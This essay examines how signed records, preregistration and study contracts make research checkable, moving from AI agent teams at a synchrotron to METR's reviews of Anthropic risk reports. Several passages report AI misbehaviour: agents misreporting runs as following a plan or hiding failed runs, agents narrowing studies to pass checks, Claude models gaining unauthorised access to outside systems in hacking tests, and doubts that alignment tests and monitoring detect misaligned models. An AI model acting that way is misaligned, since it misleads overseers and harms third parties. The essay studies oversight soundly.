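Researchers can restart a computer analysis from a checkpoint, but they cannot always restart a physical experiment, because the sample may have changed or the instrument may be booked to someone else. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, report an attempt to keep good records of such experiments at a synchrotron (a machine that produces very bright X-rays) in New York State.

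One scientist worked with a team of AI agents for more than 50 hours over three sessions, mapping how tiny rods and particles pack together in thin films. A lead agent took instructions and passed tasks to specialists. One operated the instrument, another analysed the X-ray patterns, a third chose where to measure next, and a fourth drew live plots. The system saved every message between the scientist and the agents, and among the agents.

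After each session, an AI model listed the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections in the messages, with the participant responsible for each. It linked decisions to the ideas behind them and to the code changes that followed. A link counted only if several independent passes agreed on it. By this count, the scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made 31% to 38% of the decisions. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants, counting whoever made the error, noticed it or fixed it.

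In the third session, the scientist wanted measurements as close together as 0.01 mm. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed it, but the scientist saw on the plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the positions then found and corrected the fault in its code. The problem was visible only in the positions where the instrument had measured, because a log of the agents' statements and settings would have shown 0.01 mm. A useful record of an experiment therefore has to include the instrument's own output, ideally signed at capture.

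The transcripts also recorded the scientist's mistakes. The scientist once gave the agents the wrong data folder and once a value that was off by a factor of ten, and the lead agent noticed both errors. If a result later turned out to be wrong, such a record could help show whether a person or an agent had caused the error, which a methods section seldom does.

The audit needs checking because a model had to interpret the messages. Human annotators who sorted a sample of 60 messages by purpose agreed only moderately with the model, and about as much with each other. Checks of the longer chains, such as from an idea to a decision to a code change, gave better results. Two models from OpenAI, a different company from the auditor's, confirmed between 79% and 94% of these chains, and a human annotator confirmed between 62% and 86%.

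These figures come from one scientist at one instrument. Luthra and colleagues don't describe signing or timestamping the transcripts, so outsiders have to trust that the laboratory kept them intact. The public can download the software, some of the X-ray data from the second session and an edited excerpt of that session's audit. The laboratory will release the full audit data on request, as far as the facility's security policy allows.

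## Study plans registered in advance

Signed images and agents' logs record what happened in a study. To tell whether the researchers left something out, a reader also has to know what they planned to do. If a laboratory tests a drug on twelve symptoms and publishes only the result for the one that improved, the published readings can pass every check while the rest stay on the laboratory's server.

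Preregistration means depositing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan, with a date, before running the study. Researchers usually deposit the plan in a public registry, whose operator records the date much as a timestamp service would. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) reports that ClinicalTrials.gov, a US medical trial registry that opened in 2000, has over half a million entries. OSF Registries, which belongs to the non-profit Center for Open Science, has more than 100,000. If the drug laboratory had registered its twelve symptoms, anyone could compare the list with the paper and ask about the other eleven.

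### Counting the attempts

Each extra symptom gives the laboratory another chance to be lucky. Many fields call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If the drug does nothing, a single test therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With twelve unrelated symptoms, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

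A reader who sees only the symptom that improved would put the risk at 5%, when it was really 46%.

Researchers can also raise the risk of a false alarm without measuring anything extra. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* describes a 2011 simulation that allowed researchers just five kinds of choice, such as which of two outcomes to use, whether to add participants and whether to drop one of three conditions. Together these raised the risk from 5% to over 60%. Most such choices don't change the raw data, so a signature on the raw file can't reveal them.

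Searching through data isn't always a problem. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, a 2026 post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog Error Statistics, gives the example of police who compare DNA from a crime scene with a whole database. If a false match has a chance of one in a billion and the database holds a million people, the chance of any false match is only about one in a thousand, so the police don't need to name a suspect in advance. A plan matters when a search could easily find something by luck, and the reader then needs to know how much was searched.

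For the drug study, a signed data file and a dated plan would catch different things:

| What the laboratory does | Signed data file | Dated plan |
|---|---|---|
| Edits a reading after the measurement | The hash no longer matches | No trace |
| Reports one symptom out of twelve | No trace | The plan lists twelve |
| Changes its main symptom after seeing the results | No trace | The plan names a different one |
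| Drops ten patients who did badly | No trace, if it withholds their files | The plan gives the rules for dropping patients |
| Invents readings that fit the plan | No valid instrument signature | No trace |

Every entry in the last column depends on someone reading the plan alongside the paper. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that plans should therefore be short, and compares long ones to terms of service. It recommends leaving out anything that doesn't help a reader tell planned analyses from unplanned ones.

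### Review before the results exist

With an ordinary preregistration, the journal editor still sees the results before deciding whether to publish, so authors still have a reason to find something exciting. A Registered Report is a journal article whose plan the journal reviews and accepts in principle before the results exist. *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports* (Syed and Frankenhuis, 2025) describes its two stages.

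At Stage 1 the authors submit the introduction, methods and planned analysis, and reviewers can ask for changes before the work starts. Once everyone is satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. The authors then run the study, add the results and discussion, and submit the article for Stage 2. Reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan competently and explained any departures from it. They can't ask for a new design or reject the paper because the effect didn't appear.

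In guidance issued in August 2026, the *Journal of Consumer Research* calls the Stage 1 paper a "contract". Authors have to decide in advance what they will conclude from each possible result, including no effect, and put the accepted draft in a public repository. If they depart from the plan, they must list the changes in a letter to the editor. They can't rewrite the introduction to emphasise whichever hypothesis the results supported.

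Syed and Frankenhuis count more than 300 journals that offer Registered Reports, most of them in psychology. Journals that offer the format may still publish few of them. The *Journal of Consumer Research* expects Registered Reports to be a very small proportion of its papers, because authors have to persuade reviewers that a study will be worth reading even if it finds no effect.

### The Protzko paper

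A paper that recommended preregistration became a test of whether dated plans work as evidence. *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023) reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories. The laboratories confirmed each finding in a large study and then repeated one another's studies. By the paper's measure, 86% of the replications succeeded. In a well-known 2015 project, only 36% of repeated psychology studies had given significant results. The paper credited rigorous practices, including preregistration, for its high rate, and a UC Santa Barbara press release quoted a description of the work as "an existence proof".

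The paper also stated that its authors had preregistered all the confirmatory tests, replications and analyses, both for the individual studies and for the project as a whole. It gave a link to the project's files on OSF. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2023), in *Of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, followed the link and compared the files with the paper:

| Date of file | What it contains | Where the analysis appears in the paper |
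|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Plan for analysing the "decline effect" | In the appendix |
| 2019 | Plan for exploratory analyses | Nowhere |
| About a year later | Notebooks with results | In the main text |

The decline effect is the tendency of findings to fade with continued study. Center for Open Science's *The Decline Effect* recounts how a project on the effect grew out of a 2012 meeting that included researchers on extrasensory perception, some of whom suspected that observing a phenomenon could weaken it. According to Bak-Coleman and Devezer (2024), in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, the original plan was to test whether merely studying an effect makes it shrink. The project found no such decline. The published article put most of that result in the supplement and focused on replicability, using measures the team had not registered.

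The missing plan matters because there are many ways to count successful replications. Suppose four laboratories each repeat two findings, both discovered by one of the four. Finding A replicates in all four laboratories and finding B in two, including the discoverer's. Counting every repeat gives 6 successes out of 8, or 75%. Leaving out the discoverer's repeats gives 4 out of 6, or 67%. Counting only findings that replicated in every laboratory gives 1 out of 2, or 50%. Protzko and colleagues counted the discoverers' own repeats and pooled repeats of the same finding with repeats of different ones. Those choices may have been reasonable, but without a plan readers can't tell whether the team made them before or after seeing the results each would give.

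The critics also argued, in a first version of their critique quoted in *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), that the study's design could not support a causal claim. All 16 findings went through the same rigorous process, so the project had no comparison group. A plan registered in advance would not have answered this objection.

When the critics asked about the missing registration, the authors thought it might be somewhere in their documentation. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, searched the OSF files in March 2024 and could not find a registration for the paper's causal claims either.

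*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024 after investigating for more than seven months. Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, quotes the journal's reasons, which include misstating the hypotheses the project set out to test, not preregistering the analyses behind the paper's title, choosing measures "with knowledge of the data", and reporting incompletely. The journal had asked Hullman to review the case late in the investigation. She looked for registrations of the pilot studies and found only a handful.

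The dated files let people with no access to the laboratories show that the main analysis came after the plans, even though the authors included the executive director of the organisation that runs OSF. But the files were already there when the journal accepted the paper, and it took two determined critics to compare them with the paper. One reader of Hullman's post remarked that a great many published papers have the same faults and are never retracted.

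The files show only that the measure wasn't planned, not that 86% was wrong. A much larger project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found significant results in the original direction for 151 of 274 published claims, or 55%. The two figures cover different kinds of findings and were counted differently, so the gap between them can't establish how much rigorous practices help.

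### Positive results with and without a promise to publish

Better evidence comes from comparing Registered Reports with ordinary papers. Syed and Frankenhuis report that Scheel and colleagues did this for psychology in 2021, using the first hypothesis in each paper. The data supported that hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. The gap was similar for original research and replications. Another study, with a partly overlapping sample, found support for 40% of the hypotheses in Registered Reports.

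A little arithmetic shows why 96% is hard to believe. Suppose each study has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is a common target, and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If a share *t* of the hypotheses is true, the share of positive results should be

0.80 × *t* + 0.05 × (1 − *t*)

Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the results would be positive. The 96% figure therefore suggests that authors and journals were leaving out negative results, or that researchers were adjusting their analyses until the results were positive. The 44% figure is more believable and is consistent with about half the hypotheses being true (*t* = 0.52).

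The comparison doesn't prove that the format caused the whole difference. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt, since a negative result doesn't count against publication. People who choose the format may also be more careful than average. Syed and Frankenhuis acknowledge that the few studies so far haven't ruled out such explanations.

### Criticisms and replies

The most practical complaint is that many plans are too vague to hold researchers to. Maziarz cites an assessment of 300 psychology papers which found that plans often lacked detail and that researchers often departed from them without saying so. In another study, researchers failed to report all their planned hypotheses for about half the preregistered experiments. Some of these failures are unintentional. Observers of a registered medical trial in the Netherlands saw researchers make decisions without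 realizing it, and they can't register a choice they don't foresee.

Defenders reply that departing from the plan can improve a study, for instance when an assumption behind the planned test turns out to be false, as long as researchers disclose the change. Maziarz cites a comparison of field experiments in economics which concluded that a sufficiently detailed plan leaves researchers less room to change their analysis after seeing the data.

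*Preregistration is redundant, at best* argues that preregistration neither solves the statistical problems nor reliably makes people think harder about their theories. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of "Preregistration is Redundant, at Best"* concedes much of this, agreeing that unregistered work can be excellent and registered work can be worthless. The same blog's *The Torture of Straw Men*, a reply to a related critique, defends a narrower claim, that statistics can justify treating a prediction differently from a pattern found by trawling the data.

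Syed and Frankenhuis write that researchers can run as many unplanned analyses as they like in a Registered Report if they label them as such, which answers another worry, that a plan will stop them exploring. Researchers also don't have to collect new data. They can register a plan before analysing an existing dataset, although they should declare what they already know about the data, and readers have to take their word for it.

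Maziarz's own objection applies even when everybody follows a perfect plan. Journals favor novel results, and many results depend on small details of design. If a published study reports that caffeine improves memory, a rival team can pick a dose and a memory test that it expects to show no effect, register them, follow the plan exactly and publish a surprising contradiction. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". A field could fill up with honest, registered studies that contradict each other. Registered Reports should weaken the incentive, because publication no longer depends on a surprising result, but a team could still choose a design because it expects a surprising result.

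Some of the disagreement is about trust. Lakens (2024), a psychologist who defends preregistration on logical grounds, quotes Hullman's reply that much depends on whether scientists "owe it to others to 'prove' that they followed the method". People who take colleagues at their word will see less need for a dated plan. That position is harder to defend when an author can run an entire experiment in an afternoon without anyone else knowing.

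### Thousands of versions of one experiment

Behavioural experiments on AI models are an extreme case. Researchers give a model the kind of task that psychologists give to people, either to learn about people cheaply or to learn how the model behaves. Vaccaro lists the choices involved, including the model and its version, the prompt's wording, the randomness settings, how to treat refusals, and how to turn text into scores. A researcher can change any of them in seconds, and papers usually report only one combination.

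Vaccaro demonstrated the problem with anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment combined nine models, three kinds of system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives), three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

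For each version, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The AI results ranged from below 0, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the versions chosen, a researcher could report that AI models are anchored like humans, that they aren't anchored at all, or that their estimates move away from the anchor. They could even report the same finding in three models, which would look like a careful check. Vaccaro doesn't take a side on whether the effect is real.

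The template that Vaccaro proposes asks researchers to fix these choices before collecting data:

| Part of the plan | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, settings and limits on length and retries |
| Prompts | The full text, word for word |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the researcher tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses |
| Analysis | Main outcome, statistical test, and rules for refusals and malformed answers |
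| Robustness | Every variant to be tested, with a promise to report them all |
| Later stages | Rules for changing the design, such as harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90% |
| Declaration | Confirmation that data collection has not begun |

Vaccaro argues that publishing the code would not be enough, because others could use it to repeat the version that worked but not to learn which versions had failed. A study that commits to three models and reports all three is better evidence than one that tested six and reports the best three, even if the published results are identical.

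### Running first and registering later

A dated plan doesn't show that the results came later. A researcher can run an experiment on Monday, register the version that worked on Tuesday, and report Monday's results as if they came from Wednesday. This was always possible, but with human participants each hidden experiment took time and money. Vaccaro quotes economists who doubt that preregistration has much use when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds. A researcher studying an effect that doesn't exist would need 20 attempts on average to get a false positive at the usual 5% significance threshold, which would cost $20 and take ten minutes.

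Vaccaro concludes, contrary to the economists, that cheap experiments need plans more, because cost no longer limits the search. The template addresses hidden runs mainly through the pilot history. Vaccaro admits that dishonest researchers can lie in it, but expects a written record to make lying riskier, especially if they also have to share raw outputs. Vaccaro does not estimate how many plans people write after the fact.

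A registered plan is even less likely to catch fabrication. The MIT student who described an unnamed materials company could have registered a detailed plan and then generated a dataset to match it. Readers would probably have taken the match as a good sign.

The *Journal of Consumer Research* has a stricter rule for Registered Reports. Authors must report in an appendix all data collected before the journal's conditional acceptance, and base the paper only on data collected afterwards. An author who follows this rule gains little from a lucky result in a hidden earlier run, because a false alarm has only a 5% chance of appearing again in fresh data. The journal still has to trust that the data were collected after the conditional acceptance.

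Signing could help show that data were collected after the plan was registered. When the researcher deposits the plan, the registry could return its hash, and the instrument could write this hash into every file before signing it. For an experiment on software, a program running in attested hardware could add the hash and sign the files. A genuine signed file that contains the hash can't be older than the plan. Somebody could still repeat the experiment until it succeeded. The plan could make this harder by stating that only one run counts and that its seed will be a public random number released the day after the plan is deposited.

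Even then, the researcher could still choose a design that favors the desired result. If a hidden search through Vaccaro's 2,430 versions turned up a prompt that reliably produces anchoring in one model, a fresh run would produce it again, because the effect is real for that prompt and model. The error would come if the paper claimed that AI models in general are anchored. A plan helps against this only if it covers a wide range of versions, or if the researcher is honest about the search.

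### Binding an agent to its plan

When an AI agent does the research, a plan in a registry has another weakness. The agent may run something else, through carelessness or because it changed a setting along the way, and then describe the work as if it had followed the plan. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a "study contract", a plan in a form that software can compare with what the agent ran. It has eight parts, shown here with invented examples:

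| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and scope of the claim | Does method B classify these cell images better than method A? |
| Data | Hash of the image collection |
| Methods compared | A and B |
| Measures and decision rules | Average accuracy; what to do about failed runs |
| Planned runs | 12 for each method, 24 in all |
| Evidence required | A results file for every successful run |
| Approval | The person who approved this version |
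| Permitted changes | The agent may retry a crashed run twice |

A person approves the study plan outside the conversation with the agent, and typing "yes" in the chat doesn't count. The software hashes the approved plan and records which program will translate it into instructions for each run. If anyone changes the plan or the program afterwards, the approval lapses. The agent can propose a new version, but a person has to approve it.

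The hashes link the plan to the translating program, the instructions and the recorded observations, but they don't show that the program translated the plan correctly or that the observations are genuine. Waks and Glocker assume that the software collects observations by a route the agent can't alter, but not every agent's log can guarantee this.

The contract lets an agent change its plan by following rules fixed in advance (last row of the table). To go beyond those rules, the agent has to ask for approval or label the work as exploratory. So far the prototype enforces only part of this, mainly the rules for starting and retrying runs.

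### Twenty-four planned runs

Waks and Glocker give the example of a study with 24 planned runs, of which 20 succeed. A reviewer who sees only the 20 results may find nothing wrong with them. The contract lists all 24 runs, so the software has to account for the other four.

To see what the missing runs can do, suppose that all 12 runs of method A finish, with an average accuracy of 80%. Method B finishes 8 runs with an average of 84% and crashes on the other 4. Each run uses a different selection of images, and B crashed on the hardest selections. On those four, A averaged 70%, and on the other eight it averaged 85%. The comparison depends on how the researchers treat the crashes:

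| Rule for failed runs | Method A | Method B | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 80% | 84% | B |
| Compare only selections that both methods finished | 85% | 84% | A, narrowly |
| Count a crash as 50%, no better than guessing between two answers | 80% | 73% | A |

An agent that reports only the successful runs would report that B wins. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because software that averages whatever files it finds will produce the first row by default. Waks and Glocker require the researchers to choose a rule before the results exist, and the software to list every planned run with its outcome. They don't prescribe a particular rule, so an average need not cover all 24 runs. If the agent retries a crashed run, the retry counts as a second attempt at the same run, so the total stays at 24.

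### The same files under two plans

Some faults can't be detected from the finished work alone. Suppose an agent hands over a paper, its code and its results, with no repeat of the main run on a second computer. The paper's claim is acceptable if the contract made the repeat optional, but the same files would not support the claim if the approver had required the repeat before anyone could make it.

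A reviewer without the contract has to treat the two cases alike. If the reviewer accepts such papers with probability *q*, the decision is right with probability *q* when the repeat was optional and 1 − *q* when it was compulsory. These probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. A more capable AI reviewer would face the same limit. The sensible response is to ask for the contract or decline to judge.

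Waks and Glocker tested this idea on eight pairs of study packages they had written. Each pair had one sound package and one with a planted fault. A simple checking program received each package with the approved plan, and it blocked all eight faulty packages and none of the sound ones.

They also showed the packages, one at a time, to 18 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did not receive the approved plan and were instructed to abstain if they lacked the information to decide. They flagged the planted fault in 104 of the 144 faulty packages, abstained on 32 and gave no usable answer on 8. They never called a faulty package sound, and they wrongly flagged 1 of the 144 sound ones.

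What they missed was concentrated in two packages:

| Planted fault | Judges who flagged it, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Hashes that disagree with the approved version | 18 |
| Methods compared with unequal resources | 17 |
| A broad claim based on internal evidence | 17 |
| Incomplete list of files for repeating the study | 17 |
| Changed content of a run | 16 |
| Results file that doesn't match its recorded hash | 16 |
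| No statement of how the data were divided | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

The first six faults leave a contradiction inside the package, such as two hashes that disagree, and the judges caught 101 of those 108 cases. The last two faults are missing files, and the judges caught 3 of those 36 cases, since it is hard to tell that a file should have been there.

The checker scored 8 out of 8, but it had the approved plan and, for each package, applied a rule written for the fault that Waks and Glocker had planted. The AI judges had neither, so the result doesn't show that simple programs are better than AI judges. The judges' instructions also warned them not to treat missing evidence as a defect, which is probably part of the reason they didn't report missing files. A fair comparison would give both the same information, and Waks and Glocker have not yet run one. They also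 wrote all eight pairs themselves, so the test provides little evidence about faults in real studies.

A contract covers only what happens after its approval, so it can't reveal a trial run that somebody did on another computer the day before. It also doesn't establish that a result is true. If developers reward agents for claims that pass the checks, agents could learn to propose narrow studies that are almost certain to pass. Waks and Glocker suggest testing for this by giving agents a demanding task that they can't narrow, and by judging the work's scientific value separately from whether it followed the contract.

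## What outsiders can check in AI companies' safety reports

AI companies run experiments on their own models and publish the results, often as safety claims about how dangerous a model is or how well its safeguards work. Readers usually get only the safety report, whereas the AI judges that Waks and Glocker tested received the files behind each study. Sometimes readers can't even be sure which model the company tested.

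### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download and run. Meta announced a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, which was enough for second place behind a Google model. LMArena shows visitors the answers of two unnamed models, asks which answer they prefer, and turns the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its contests:

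1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64

A different model scored 1417. LMArena listed it as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Meta's announcement called it an experimental chat version. People who compared the two noticed that the leaderboard version wrote longer, chattier answers full of emojis.

Within days, LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests, changed its rules for companies, and added the downloadable version, which entered the ranking in 32nd place. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom versions.

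The votes were genuine, but the score belonged to a different model from the public version of Maverick, much as some AI research agents credited a new method with the baseline's score. If LMArena had listed the hash of the model files behind each score, anyone could have downloaded Maverick, hashed it and found the mismatch. But LMArena presumably received only the model's answers, so it would have had to trust Meta to supply the right hash, unless protected hardware had attested to the files in use.

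A hash would also not have revealed how many versions Meta tried. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. If all 27 were equally good and luck in the voting gave each score a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Readers need to know about the other 26 versions to correct for this.

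### What METR was able to see

Leaderboard visitors could at least download Maverick and compare. Claims about danger are harder to check, because they often concern models a company hasn't released or tests it won't describe. Anthropic has let outsiders look at some of this material. Its main reviewer is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR compared redacted and unredacted drafts. It concluded that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had marked them accurately. METR's staff acknowledged at the time that their methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

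METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, examined Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. According to METR (2026), the main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's alignment tests would have detected a model with harmful aims.

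The terms of three later reviews varied a good deal:

| Review | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, on AI doing research | A private supplement with the survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | Redact it or veto it; did neither |
| October 2026, on misaligned models | The internal version of the August risk report, and nothing else | Redact it or veto it; did neither |
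| November 2026, on the pace of AI research | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

METR has said it wants to limit such rights to redaction, and in October Anthropic moved in that direction. A Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), reports that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic kept no veto over the METR staff's published risk analysis.

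A reader who has both a risk report and its review still has to check that the review covers the same version of the report. METR reviewed two versions of the March report, dated 11 February and 3 March. It wrote two reviews of the next report because it expected Anthropic to revise the text in response, and it warned that the wording might still change. If each review included the hash of the file METR read, readers could quickly check whether the public copy was identical.

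### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the updated version of the May review, shows how a safety claim can rest on thin evidence. Anthropic claimed a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of how well models work independently had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

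The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%, and if all 16 employees had put it at 40%, the result would have been a unanimous "Unlikely".

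Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged these five directly and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had either been forecasting an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had contacted only those whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think the messages had pushed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of them.

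One of the five never directly answered the question. METR (2026) treated this as a significant issue in its original review because Anthropic had in effect counted a missing response as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR dropped the point from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence.

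Of the five significant issues, only this one concerned a mismatch between a record and a report. Another was the coarse answer box. METR also doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because its earlier experiments had found that they judge it poorly. It wanted an explicit argument that automating AI research would become dangerous before automating fields such as biology or computer security did. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing people entirely, for instance by running all the experiments while humans choose the direction.

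METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Anthropic's evidence had not persuaded it, and without the outside evidence METR would probably have asked for much more information.

### Records that Anthropic had missed

In August 2026 Anthropic published a second risk report, of 186 pages. It had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses other admissions, such as a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. A company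 would not invent admissions like these, but outsiders can't tell whether the report leaves out anything worse.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of the new estimate. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

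An accident from the same summer shows that a company can also lose track of its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. The partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents and announced them on 30 July.

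In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent had missed some, though nobody had altered any. If the testing software had added an entry to a hash chain for each run, including the network settings it used, Anthropic could have compared the number of runs with the number of transcripts in its search. Each entry would also need to record the actual network connection, because the intended setting was "no internet".

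### Not yet twice as fast

The August report also covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, for which Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

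In the public version of the report, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

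METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR made its own estimate in the eleven-week study that it published the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures. METR found that Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models less to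 benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

The threshold falls inside most of these ranges, so no record of the data, however well protected, could show whether Anthropic had crossed it in July. The threshold also depends on what Anthropic expects, which nobody can measure. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study or see its unredacted version, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

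Outsiders also cannot check some of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the recent jump is clearest when the graph includes models that Anthropic has not released. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A suspicious reader could download Llama 4 and examine it, but here readers have to trust that the unreleased models exist, that they got those scores, and that METR checked.

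### Would signed records have helped?

The missed transcripts and the disagreements over these reports fall into three groups: records that were wrong or incomplete, evidence that nobody collected or that the public can't see, and differences of judgement.

| What went wrong or was in dispute | Kind of problem | What signed records would have added |
|---|---|---|
| One missing answer counted as a no | Record and report differ | A signed file of all 16 answers would have let METR do the count itself |
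| Four employees changed their answers after follow-up | Incomplete record | Signed first answers and full messages would show what changed and how |
| Missed transcripts | Incomplete record | A chained log of every run would have exposed the shortfall |
| Nothing below "under 50%" on the survey | Missing evidence | Nothing |
| Evidence of faster research removed from METR's study | Evidence withheld | Proof that the evidence existed, but not what it showed |
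| "Not yet" two or "roughly" two | Judgement about wording | A fixed private version for later comparison |
| Whether the tests would notice a misaligned model | Judgement | Nothing |
| Whether faster research is dangerous before full automation | Judgement | Nothing |

Signed records would therefore have helped more with the smaller problems than with the large ones. METR found no fabricated data in these reviews, but it wasn't conducting a fraud investigation. For the October review, it had only Anthropic's own document. A company that wanted to deceive a reviewer would be more likely to leave out a bad result than to edit one, and signatures don't reveal omissions.

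Cotra goes further in an earlier essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Cotra thinks companies and outside investigators first need to publish much more evidence, enough for other scientists to form their own opinions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but not that they had made the right judgement calls.

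That is a good argument against starting with elaborate checks of vague claims. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because a company that decides in 2028 to make its claims precise can't retroactively sign and timestamp the logs of a test it ran in 2026.

### Why companies withhold evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's redactions to the November study were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". They covered most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. By comparison, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic,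 Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could state that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is plausible. If a study describes which methods made research twice as fast, rivals can copy them, and a faster race would worry the people who read risk reports. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders can't tell the stated motive from the commercial one. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the study at all, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version.

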